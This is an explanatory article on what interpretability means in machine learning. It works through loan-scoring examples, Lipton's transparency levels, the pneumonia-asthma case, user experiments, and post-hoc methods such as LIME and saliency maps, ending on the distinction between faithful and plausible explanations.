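# What "interpretability" means in machine learning, and why there is no single definition

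## The word and the models it is applied to

In machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers learn tasks from examples, interpretability is the property that lets a person understand how a model works or why it produces a particular output. Researchers disagree about how to define it more precisely. The word still affects which models people choose. A hospital or a bank may reject the more accurate of two models because its staff consider the other one interpretable.

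In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton observed that papers often called a model interpretable without defining the term. He reasoned that either everyone agrees on the meaning but nobody has written it down, or the term is ill-defined and the claims have a "quasi-scientific character". He concluded that it is ill-defined, because papers gave different and occasionally conflicting reasons for seeking interpretability. They also disagreed about what makes a model interpretable. Some attributed it to transparency, meaning that a person can follow how the model works, and others to explanations that a separate method produces after training. Lipton based this judgement on his reading of the literature and did not count papers. He was prompted by the claim that linear models are preferable to deep neural networks because they are interpretable.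 To understand why someone might believe or doubt that claim, one needs to know what these models are.

### Models, parameters and training

A machine learning model is a function that turns an input into a prediction or other output. For example, it might take facts about a loan applicant and return a probability of repayment. Training is the procedure that sets its parameters, the numbers that determine how it treats its inputs. In supervised learning, the most familiar kind, developers collect past cases with known answers, such as borrowers who did or did not repay, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs come close to those answers. The developers set some cases aside as test data and usually judge the model by its accuracy on them.

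A linear model multiplies each input by a parameter, called its weight, and adds up the results. Increasing an input raises the total if its weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. Logistic regression, a linear model common in medicine and lending, adds a step that turns the total into a probability.

A decision tree is a branching series of questions. For example, has the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and if so, was it more than 30 days late? Each answer leads either to another question or to an end point, called a leaf, which holds the prediction. Training determines the questions and their cut-offs.

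A neural network passes its inputs through layers of small units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, applies a simple operation to it (replacing negative totals with zero, for example) and passes the result to the next layer. One unit is hardly more complicated than a linear model, but a deep network has many layers and may have billions of weights. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what the numbers in the middle layers stand for.

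People use "black box" both for a model whose workings are hidden and for one whose workings are fully visible but still not understood. A one-line formula that a lender keeps secret is a black box in the first sense, while a neural network that nobody can follow is one in the second, even if a laboratory has published every parameter.

### Five test cases

Claims about interpretability are easier to check against specific models. Each of the five models below takes a loan application and returns a decision.

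The short loan score is an invented linear model with two inputs:

score = 3 + 2 × (years in job) − 4 × (late payments)

The lender approves at 5 or more. An applicant with four years in the job and one late payment scores 3 + 8 − 4 = 7, and the lender approves. With a second late payment, the score falls to 3 + 8 − 8 = 3, and the lender refuses. Anyone can see from the weights that a late payment lowers the score by as much as two years in the job raise it. The refused applicant can work out that one more year in the job would bring the score to 5. Real credit scoring is fairly similar. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-score company, trains its models by logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason. The models' inputs include the number of late payments, the debt ratio and the average age of the applicant's accounts.

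The huge linear model has the same form, with 10,000 inputs instead of two. Most of these inputs are engineered, meaning developers computed them from the raw records because they improved the predictions. A typical input might be the logarithm of last quarter's card spending divided by the average for the applicant's postcode.

The deep decision tree has 20 levels of yes-or-no questions. If every branch reaches the last level, the tree has 2²⁰ leaves, a little over a million, but a decision about any one applicant uses only 20 questions.

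The large language model is the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. Its developers first trained it to predict the next piece of a text, then to respond to requests. A bank can paste in an application and ask for a decision. If the bank also asks for the reasons, the model will respond with a fluent paragraph.

The last item on the list is the human loan officer, who reads the file, decides, and can give reasons. The officer is not a model in the sense above, but is included because people often hold machines to the standard of human decision-makers. Lipton found authors suggesting that people are interpretable because they can explain their actions. He asked which notion of interpretability such explanations satisfy, since they are unlikely to reveal how a brain reached its decision. If a spoken explanation is enough to make the officer interpretable, it is hard to see why the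 language model's paragraph should count for nothing, and if neither explanation counts, the human officers banks have always relied on are black boxes too.

### The word before deep learning

Computer scientists wanted programs that people could understand decades before deep networks, and the early demand had little to do with machine learning. Expert systems, the leading AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s, applied if-then rules that their builders had drawn from human specialists. *A historical perspective of explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by Confalonieri, Coba and colleagues, describes two commands that doctors could use to question MYCIN, a program that advised them on infections. The "why" command moved up the chain of reasoning to the goal that a step served, and "how" moved down it to show how the program had reached a goal. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence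 and Expert Systems*, the British AI researcher Donald Michie defined an expert system as a source of both advice and explanation, so a program that only gave correct answers would not have qualified. But according to *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020), the rule sets grew so complex that users could no longer follow them easily, and by the early 1980s researchers were studying how to make them easier to understand.

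"Comprehensible" was also the usual term in early machine learning. According to *Computational Intelligence Methods for Rule-Based Data Understanding* (Duch, Setiono and Żurada, 2004), the field began with the explicit aim of discovering rules that people could put into natural language, similar to those a human expert might write. Ryszard Michalski was among the chief advocates of this kind of learning. *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* (Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues, 1986) described a program that learned decision rules in three medical domains and matched the accuracy of human experts.

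Researchers mostly assumed that a learned rule was comprehensible if it was short. A learning program needs some way to choose among the unlimited number of hypotheses that fit its data, and Michalski observed in 1983 that the usual criterion was simplicity. Researchers measured simplicity by counting rules and conditions. The idea that simpler rules are easier to understand typically went unchallenged, according to *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018).

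An early experiment tested a related assumption, that categories with short descriptions come naturally to people. *Machine Learning, Clustering, and Polymorphy*, a paper from the mid-1980s that went online in 2013, reports that 13 people tried to sort pictures of toy trains into the two groups that one of Michalski's programs had found. The program described one group as trains with a short car and a closed top, and the other as trains with two cars or with a jagged-topped car. None of the 13 managed the sorting, though five came from a mathematics or computer science research group. The sample was small, and finding a grouping unaided is harder than applying a stated rule, but the program's short descriptions clearly had not produced categories that came naturally to people.

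Michie proposed a stricter standard in 1988. A weak learner improves its predictions as it receives more data. A strong learner must also state what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner must also teach its hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than someone who has studied only the data. Nobody demonstrated the ultra-strong criterion until 2018, when Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues published *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. They found that people could not work out a relation from examples, but could apply it correctly to new cases when given the definition that a program had learned from examples. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) concludes that Michie's criterion makes explanation an empirical question, so researchers should test whether people can use what the machine has taught them.

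Meanwhile most of the field had dropped the demand for comprehensibility. Muggleton and colleagues argue that accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not, so the definitions of machine learning that became standard in the 1990s kept only accuracy. Duch and colleagues explain the change differently, saying that it is not always feasible to learn rules of the kind an expert might write. Both explanations could be true, and both favoured statistical methods over symbolic ones. A few researchers kept working on comprehensibility. *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, from the mid-1990s, presented a way to turn a trained neural network into a readable decision tree that classified cases as the network did. *Machine Intelligibility and the Duality Principle* (1996) urged programmers to give all software a readable layer of logic on top of its ordinary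 code. But *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, calls the two decades from the early 1990s an "Explainability Winter", in which work on explanation declined along with expert systems.

The revival came with the success of machine learning. Between 2015 and 2017 researchers published LRP, LIME and Grad-CAM, three of the best-known methods for explaining the outputs of neural networks. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI, for explainable AI, to 2004, and its popularity to a later research programme of DARPA, the American military's research agency. The law added pressure in 2016, when the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lipton's paper appeared that year. By then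 "interpretable" was used for short rules, teachable concepts, pictures of what a network responds to and the reasons a bank owes its customers.

### What accuracy leaves out

Lipton asked why people want interpretability. The standard measures of a supervised model need only its predictions and the right answers, so they work whether or not anyone can understand the model. Someone who still asks for an interpretation after seeing the score must therefore want something the score does not capture. For instance, an employer who automates hiring wants productive staff but also wants the process to be ethical and legal, and nobody knows how to write ethics into the quantity that training optimizes. Lipton argues that people demand interpretability when a model's performance on test data does not reflect the real consequences of using it.

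*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large American project from the mid-1990s that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than one who survived; guessing gives 0.5.) The project nevertheless rejected the networks as too risky for real patients and used logistic regression instead.

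The reason was a rule learned by another method in the study, which was less accurate than the networks but produced rules that people could read. According to that rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where they did so well that they died less often than other patients. The pattern in the data was real, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients who most needed to be admitted.

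Test data could not have exposed the problem. The asthmatic patients in the test set had received the same intensive care, so rating them as low risk improved a model's score. No one had observed the neural networks using the asthma pattern, but the researchers inferred that the networks must have learned it because a cruder method had. They knew several ways to repair a network, such as retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they decided against using one because it might have learned similar patterns that no one had spotted. For example, if pregnant women had also received quicker treatment, a network might rate them as low risk too, and they would be sent home. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could fix it by finding one negative weight and changing it to zero or a positive number.

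Their fear was reasonable. Caruana and colleagues later reanalyzed one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, using a newer kind of model that adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. Doctors can inspect every curve. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the original study had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspect that, as with asthma, these patients received earlier and more aggressive care. Readability did not reduce accuracy in this case. The new model reached an AUC of 0.857, higher than logistic regression at 0.843 and higher than the less readable random forests and boosted trees in the same comparison.

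Whether the pneumonia models were wrong depends on their use. In later slides titled *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired version a good model for health insurers but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die given the care that hospitals actually provide, and under that care, patients with asthma do have a lower risk. Reading the model did not show which use was intended, so seeing the danger required someone who knew about asthma and what the hospital meant to do with the predictions.

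Lipton lists five aims of interpretability: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decision-making. Papers cite trust most readily, but he finds the term unclear. If trusting a model means being confident that it will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and interpretability adds nothing. Trust could also mean that people feel at ease with the model, or that they are willing to hand control to it. Whether they should hand over control depends on which cases the model gets wrong. People lose nothing by relying on a model that errs only where they would too, but it still needs a supervisor if it gets wrong the cases they find easy.

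One hope for interpretability is that reading a model will show what causes what. Supervised training finds associations but does not guarantee that they are causal, as the asthma rule shows. Lipton acknowledges that an interpretation may suggest hypotheses, which scientists must then test by experiment.

He discusses the pneumonia case under transferability. A model may have to work in conditions unlike those of its training data, and sometimes using the model changes those conditions. If a hospital follows the model's advice and stops giving asthmatic patients intensive care, they are no longer low-risk. Credit scores have a milder form of the problem. A borrower can ask for a higher credit limit, spend no more than before, and so improve their debt ratio without becoming more likely to repay. Such gaming is presumably easier when everyone can read the formula, which gives a lender a reason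 to want less interpretability.

Informativeness matters when a person makes the final decision and uses the model for help. Lipton draws an analogy to a doctoral student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper. The name of a conference would answer her question, but she couldn't do much with it alone. A diagnostic model might likewise be more useful to a doctor if it also provided similar past cases, which could help without revealing how the model works. Correcting the asthma weight, however, required knowing how the model works. A method can therefore serve one of the five aims well and be useless for another.

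The remaining aim, fairness, drew attention as courts began using predictions of reoffending when deciding whom to detain. High accuracy gives little assurance that such predictions do not discriminate by race, so people ask what they are based on. European rules also suggested that people affected by a decision should be able to contest it. Lipton argues that this requires an explanation to give reasons that could turn out to be false, and a way to change the decision if they are. The short loan score meets both conditions. An applicant refused with a score of 3 can show that the bank recorded the second late payment by mistake, which raises the score to 7. Lipton found that little of the published work on interpretability dealt with contesting decisions.

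## A model that a person can follow

Anyone can check the short loan score by redoing the sum, which makes it transparent. Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency. Simulatability applies to the whole model, decomposability to its individual parts, and algorithmic transparency to the procedure that trained it. A model can be transparent at one level but not at the others, like the huge linear model.

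### Simulatability

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. The short loan score takes two multiplications, an addition, a subtraction and a comparison with 5. The huge linear model takes 10,000 multiplications, so a person who needed ten seconds to multiply each input by its weight and add the result would spend almost 28 hours on one applicant. For a language model that uses a billion of its weights for each word, a person doing one multiplication a second would need almost 32 years per word. Nobody can list the calculations behind a decision by the loan officer.

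Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human abilities are limited enough that the disagreement can span only a few orders of magnitude. People may argue about whether 30 inputs are too many, but not about whether a billion weights are. He concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable. A linear model with enough inputs, a long enough list of rules or a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A network with two inputs, three units in the middle and one output needs only nine multiplications, which a person could do by hand.

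The deep decision tree is harder to classify. Reading all 1,048,575 of its questions at one per second would take 12 days, but a clerk could decide one application in a few minutes by answering 20 of them. Each extra level adds one question to the path and doubles the number of leaves. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for a single prediction.

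The difference matters to anyone who has to check the tree. A refused applicant can follow her own 20 answers and find any that the bank recorded wrongly. A regulator who wants to know whether the tree treats anyone unfairly has to consider all the leaves, because any leaf could contain a rule as dangerous as the asthma rule. In a linear model, the two measures give the same number because every prediction uses every nonzero weight.

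Researchers still have to choose between the measures when they compare models of different types. *ConceptTree* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, compares decision trees with sparse linear models, in which most weights are zero. It counts the concepts used along the path to each decision in a tree, which averaged three or four tests, and all the nonzero weights in a linear model. The trees used fewer concepts on three named tasks, and the study concludes that they suit interpretable robot decisions better. These counts fairly compare the work behind one decision. A comparison of total size would also have to count the branches that a given decision never reaches, and might favour the linear model.

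### Decomposability

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Lipton gives the example of a tree node that stands for all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. The short loan score passes, since anyone can explain what a late payment is and why it lowers the score by four points. The deep tree also passes if its questions are as plain as "has the applicant missed a payment in the past year?", even though nobody could read them all. The huge linear model fails because of its inputs. Its weights work the same way as those of the short score, but a weight on the logarithm of a spending ratio has no obvious meaning to an applicant or a loan officer. The language model also fails because, although its inputs are ordinary words, it processes them with billions of weights that have no intuitive meaning.

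Even a weight on a plain input can mislead. Lipton's example is the association between vaccination and the risk of flu, which can be positive or negative depending on whether the model's inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency. Some invented numbers show how this happens. Suppose that 1,000 old people and 1,000 young people live in a town, and that the vaccine lowers everyone's risk of flu by five percentage points:

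| Group | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 people, 15% catch flu | 200 people, 20% catch flu |
| Young | 200 people, 1% catch flu | 800 people, 6% catch flu |

Among the vaccinated, 120 old people and 2 young people catch flu, or 12.2% of the 1,000. Among the unvaccinated, 40 old people and 48 young people do, or 8.8%. A linear model whose only input is vaccination learns

risk = 8.8 + 3.4 × (vaccinated)

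and appears to show that the vaccine causes flu. Once the developers add age as an input, the model becomes

risk = 6 + 14 × (old) − 5 × (vaccinated)

and the weight on vaccination changes sign. Neither model contains an arithmetical error. The weight in the smaller model is positive because most of the vaccinated are old, and the model has no other way to represent age. So a weight measures the strength of an association only relative to the other inputs, and a reader who sees one weight alone cannot tell what it would be if the developers had chosen different inputs.

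The philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, accepts the problem but denies that it makes linear models less interpretable. He separates understanding a model from using it to understand the world. Someone who reads the smaller flu model knows exactly what it will do, which is to add 3.4 points for every vaccinated person. They do not know whether vaccination is dangerous, but Räz treats that as a question about how the model relates to the world. His reply works for a person who only wants to predict the model's output. It is less help to the hospital in the pneumonia case, because the staff needed to know whether it would be safe to act on the weight on asthma.

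### Algorithmic transparency

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians understand how a linear model's total error on the training data changes with its weights. In standard linear regression, the error forms a bowl with a single lowest point, so they can prove that training will reach one best solution, even for datasets nobody has seen yet. (If two inputs carry exactly the same information, several sets of weights fit equally well, but they give the same predictions.) Lipton suggests that such a proof may give some confidence in a model that has to retrain itself automatically on new data.

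The huge linear model passes this test as easily as the short loan score would if a bank had trained it. Deep networks fail it. Lipton wrote in 2016 that their training procedures were powerful, but that researchers did not understand how they worked and could not guarantee that they would succeed on a new problem. Decision trees fall in between. As Räz describes the standard procedure, the algorithm tries every input and every cut-off, keeps the split that reduces the error most, repeats this within each branch, and then prunes the tree. Each step is easy to follow, but picking the best split each time may not produce the best tree overall, and a small change in the training data can produce a different tree. The loan officer fails this test too, and Lipton remarks that humans have none of the three forms of transparency.

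A guarantee that training found the best 10,000 weights for the bank's data is of little use to a loan applicant, because it doesn't explain why the bank refused the loan.

### Are linear models more interpretable than neural networks?

Lipton uses these distinctions to dispute the claim that prompted his paper, that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks in every sense. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they lose simulatability when they have many inputs and decomposability when developers engineer those inputs heavily. A linear model often needs many heavily engineered inputs to match a network's accuracy. In Lipton's own work on medical records, linear models could approach the accuracy of neural networks only by giving up decomposability. Networks can work on raw or lightly processed data, so a person can at least understand their inputs. They also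 learn internal representations that researchers can visualize or describe in words. Lipton grants that linear models have the better record in the study of the natural world, but he knows of no theoretical reason why that must be so.

In this argument, networks count as decomposable because their inputs are readable. But Lipton's own definition also requires every parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, which the weights of a deep network lack. Replacing the huge linear model with a network therefore makes the inputs easier to read but the weights harder to interpret.

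Räz objects to the point about size, because more inputs make every kind of model harder to grasp, not just linear ones. He names four things that lower interpretability: the number of inputs, the size of the model, curved effects of a single input, and interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Deep networks usually do badly on all four. A linear model has no curved effects or interactions, however many inputs it has. Nobody can work through the huge linear model by hand, but anyone can look up one weight and know how raising that input by one will change the total for every applicant. A person can't do this with the tree, because knowing how it behaves in one branch doesn't help predict how it behaves in another. Räz concludes that people understand a linear model from the form of its equation, and a tree from the way it divides applicants into groups.

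Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that on tables of meaningful facts, such as age or number of past strokes, most methods predict about equally well and it is often difficult to beat logistic regression. If so, a bank rarely needs 10,000 engineered inputs, and Lipton's trade-off seldom arises in lending. They agree that neural networks have the advantage on images, sound and text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Lipton is still right that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, but for a table of loan applications, a small linear model is easier to follow in all three of his senses.

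### Constraints chosen by the field

Rudin and colleagues do not look for one property that all interpretable models share. They define an interpretable model as one that obeys a "domain-specific set of constraints" which make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. Training then means finding the model f that minimizes

average loss(f) + C × interpretability penalty(f)

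among all the models that satisfy a given interpretability constraint. The loss measures how far the predictions are from the right answers. The number C sets how much accuracy the developers will give up for a lower penalty.

Suppose a bank sets the penalty equal to the number of inputs, and the average loss is 0.20 for the short loan score and 0.15 for the huge linear model. With C at 0.001, the short score totals 0.202 and the huge model 10.15, so the bank chooses the short score. With C at 0.000001, the totals are about 0.20 and 0.16, so it chooses the huge model. The bank could also impose a constraint that every model must satisfy regardless of its loss, for example that an extra late payment must never improve an applicant's chances. This is called a monotonicity constraint, because the output may move in only one direction as the input rises.

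Rudin and colleagues expect the constraints to differ between fields. For data in tables, interpretability usually includes sparsity, the use of few inputs. Sparsity makes little sense for photographs, because a model that used only a few pixels would not be easier to understand. For images they prefer networks that compare parts of a picture with known examples. Other fields might require that a model obey the laws of physics. They doubt that anyone could list every constraint, just as nobody could list every measure of accuracy.

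Unlike Lipton's three levels, this definition gives developers a procedure to follow. But developers must choose the penalty and constraints themselves, and the mathematics works equally well with a constraint that helps nobody. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that a model that solves the equation may still not be interpretable enough to use, and that developers may have to revise their definition several times with experts in the field.

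In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) applied the definition to car insurance and set six requirements for a pricing model. It must show exactly how each input affects the output and how inputs interact, rank the inputs by importance, and use few of them. Certain effects must run in one direction only, so that a worse claims record, for example, never lowers the expected number of claims. Predictions should also change smoothly.

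Their model has a separate component, usually a small neural network, for each input and for some pairs of inputs, and it adds up the results. An actuary can plot each component as a curve or a heat map and see everything the model does with that input or pair. Laub and colleagues tested it on 163,212 Belgian motor policies. A selection procedure reduced 11 inputs to seven and added five pairs, so 12 charts show the whole finished model. It predicted the number of claims slightly better than six other models, including an ordinary neural network. Its average absolute error was 0.2157 claims per policy, compared with 0.2172 for the network and 0.2177 for the generalized linear model that insurers traditionally use.

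The insurance model does not fit Lipton's scheme well. Nobody could work through its networks by hand, and Laub and colleagues explicitly do not require every parameter to have a meaning. They count the model as interpretable because it meets all six requirements. A version of the flu problem also remains, because what each chart shows depends on which other charts the model contains. After they added the pairs, four of the seven single inputs, including latitude and longitude, became less important on their own. Meeting the requirements also does not prove that actuaries or customers understand the model better, which has to be tested in experiments with people.

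### Experiments with simpler models

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand and told participants that a machine had learned them from studying aliens. The rules recommended meals in one version and medicines in the other. Participants knew nothing about aliens beforehand, so they had to rely on the rules. They were asked to predict the recommendation for a particular alien, check a recommendation already made, or decide whether changing one fact would make a difference. The researchers recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed data from the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take unusually long breaks.

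New concepts slowed people down the most. When the rules relied on an extra intermediate concept, a condition built from several facts, people took about six seconds longer to reach the right answer. An extra line added about one second, and repeating the same condition in several lines made no clear difference. People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rule included the concept's definition than when the concept was named and defined separately. This is evidence against the idea that dividing a model into named parts makes it easier to follow. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, possibly because the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed. People did make more errors on questions about a changed fact than on plain prediction.

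In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Participants saw the weights of a linear model that approximated the network, the rules of a decision tree that did so, or both. Weights helped most with the wines, whose attributes had roughly straight-line effects, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, whose attributes did not. People predicted less accurately when they had to use the tree from memory instead of on the screen, but this did not happen with the weights. As in the alien experiments, they also did worse when they had to work out what change would alter the result, which is what an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan has to do. Because the weights and trees only approximated the network, a participant could read either correctly and still predict the wrong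 classification.

People understand very small rules about equally well however they are written. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) tested four ways of writing a rule for loans or fraud, and between 92% and 100% of answers correctly identified how a given condition affected the prediction. But respondents from finance and risk preferred a rule that stated the direction of each effect in 57% of their assessments, while AI researchers preferred points-based versions in 72% of theirs.

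People want interpretability to help them predict what a model will do, rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured all three in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and some participants saw its weights as well as the prediction, while others saw only the prediction. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded price, so almost any difference in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

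In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of 12 apartments after a practice round. Those who saw the weights of the two-input model were clearly the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-input model as a black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. They reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but this did not change their estimates. The difference in confidence was not significant when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 people and lower apartment prices.

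The last two apartments tested whether people would catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not, and the repeat experiment found the same. So people's ability to predict the model improved, their reliance on it stayed the same, and their ability to catch its errors got worse. But people who saw all eight weights did worst at predicting the model, worse even than people who saw none.

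Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights were no worse at catching errors. In the fourth, with 800 people, those who saw the weights were again worse at catching errors, but the gap largely disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Distraction is therefore a plausible explanation, which suggests a simple remedy of pointing out unusual inputs. All four experiments used members of the public and one kind of model, so doctors or loan officers might behave differently.

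Later research has also not found that these benefits reliably go together. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose results were often inconsistent across trust, understanding and performance, and reports that rule-based explanations often made people rely more on predictions, even wrong ones. In the view of Rudin and colleagues, an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, so interpretability will not always increase trust. The apartment experiments are a problem even for this more modest view, because people who saw the model's weights did not rely on it more when it was right, and in three of the four experiments they corrected it less when it was badly wrong.

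The researchers themselves did benefit from the model's transparency. They designed the misleading apartment by reading the weights and noticing how much an extra bathroom raised the predicted price. Caruana and colleagues found the asthma pattern in much the same way, by studying a model before any hospital used it.

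## Explanations produced after the model is trained

A model that nobody can follow may still count as interpretable in another sense if people can learn something useful about its outputs after training. Lipton calls this post-hoc interpretability. The information comes from an additional method, which need not show how the model reached its output. Developers can therefore train the most accurate model they can and explain it later.

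### Saliency maps, LIME and similar cases

A saliency map is a picture that marks the parts of an image to which a network's output is most sensitive. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented a version for networks that label photographs. Such a network gives a photograph a score for each possible label. To investigate why "dog" scored highest, a program calculates the gradient for each pixel, which is how fast the dog score would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The program then draws pixels with large gradients as bright and the rest as dark, and the viewer may see a bright patch over the dog's head.

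The gradient of a linear model is its weights, as *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) illustrates with a two-input example. For every applicant, the gradient of the short loan score is 2 for years in the job and −4 for late payments. A network's gradient varies with the input, and Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different saliency map.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works on any model that takes inputs and returns outputs. Ribeiro and Singh (2016) proposed it in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It explains a prediction by training a simple model to imitate the original near one input. LIME generates similar inputs, collects the original model's predictions for them, and fits a linear model with few features to those predictions. The features with the largest weights count as the important ones.

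The short loan score shows what such an explanation can and cannot reveal. Take the approved applicant with four years in the job and one late payment, and vary each input by one in either direction:

| Late payments | 3 years in job | 4 years in job | 5 years in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9, approve | 11, approve | 13, approve |
| 1 | 5, approve | 7, approve | 9, approve |
| 2 | 1, refuse | 3, refuse | 5, approve |

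If approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the linear model that best fits these nine decisions is

approval ≈ 7/9 + (years in job − 4)/6 − (late payments − 1)/3

A late payment counts against the applicant twice as much as a year in the job counts in their favour, as in the score itself. Another applicant has ten years in the job and one late payment. All nine neighbours score at least 13, so the lender approves them all, and both weights in the fitted model are zero. This explanation matches the lender's decision for the applicant and all the neighbours, but someone who read only this explanation would conclude that the lender ignores late payments.

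Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, compares a local linear explanation to a tangent, a straight line that touches a curve at one point and may move away from it quickly on either side. The explanation also depends on which neighbouring points the program uses. LIME samples these points, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that this sampling is one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

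A local explanation can still expose a serious fault, even when nobody understands the whole network. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli describes how LIME revealed that a network trained to tell wolves from huskies was relying on snow, because the wolves in its training pictures generally stood in snow and the huskies did not.

To explain a decision by similar cases, a program runs the new case through the network, records the numbers computed in its middle layers, and shows the past cases whose numbers are closest. Suppose a bank's network has two units in its middle layer, which give 0.9 and 0.1 for a new applicant. A past borrower with 0.8 and 0.2 is much closer than one with 0.1 and 0.9, so the bank would show the loan officer the first borrower's file. Lipton compares this to doctors citing case studies to support a treatment. The officer learns which borrowers the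 network represents alike, but still has to guess what they have in common.

Methods like these are available for almost any model. A decision tree has no useful gradient, because its output jumps at each cut-off, but LIME can explain it. Such methods can also produce explanations for the huge linear model and the language model. So post-hoc interpretability gives a bank little reason to prefer one model to another unless the bank also considers how good the explanations are.

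### Why the loan officer passes

Lipton argues that if people are interpretable at all, they are interpretable only in this sense. The loan officer has none of the three forms of transparency but can tell an applicant that two late payments in one year were the problem, and the applicant can use that information.

Lipton writes that people may decide by one process and explain their decisions by another. He points to hiring and college admissions, where journalists and social scientists have shown that praise for qualities such as "leadership" often disguises racial or gender discrimination. Developers could reproduce this problem, deliberately or not, if they tuned explanations until users were satisfied. He therefore says that papers claiming post-hoc interpretability should state an objective and show that their explanations achieve it.

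### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. The two are easy to confuse, but an explanation can lack either one. A complete record of a language model's calculations would be perfectly faithful but would not convince people. A program trained to imitate explanations written by people will probably produce plausible ones, but that training does not make them faithful.

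Jacovi and Goldberg invented an extreme case in which explanations help users but have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. A system highlights the words that supposedly led a model to its answer. It highlights random meaningful words, such as nouns and verbs, when the answer is right, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and doubt the others, so they make better decisions with the system than without it.

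The system would pass a test of usefulness and does convey information about when to doubt the model, but it would not help a user who wanted to know why the model gave a particular answer. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue in itself.

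People asked whether an explanation looks right can judge only its plausibility, because they don't know how the model reasoned. Researchers therefore use indirect tests to check whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning. In an erasure test, they delete the words that the explanation ranks as most important and check whether the prediction changes. This test compares only outputs, and it assumes that each word contributes independently. If either of two words is enough for the model to reach its answer, deleting one won't change the prediction, even though the model used it.

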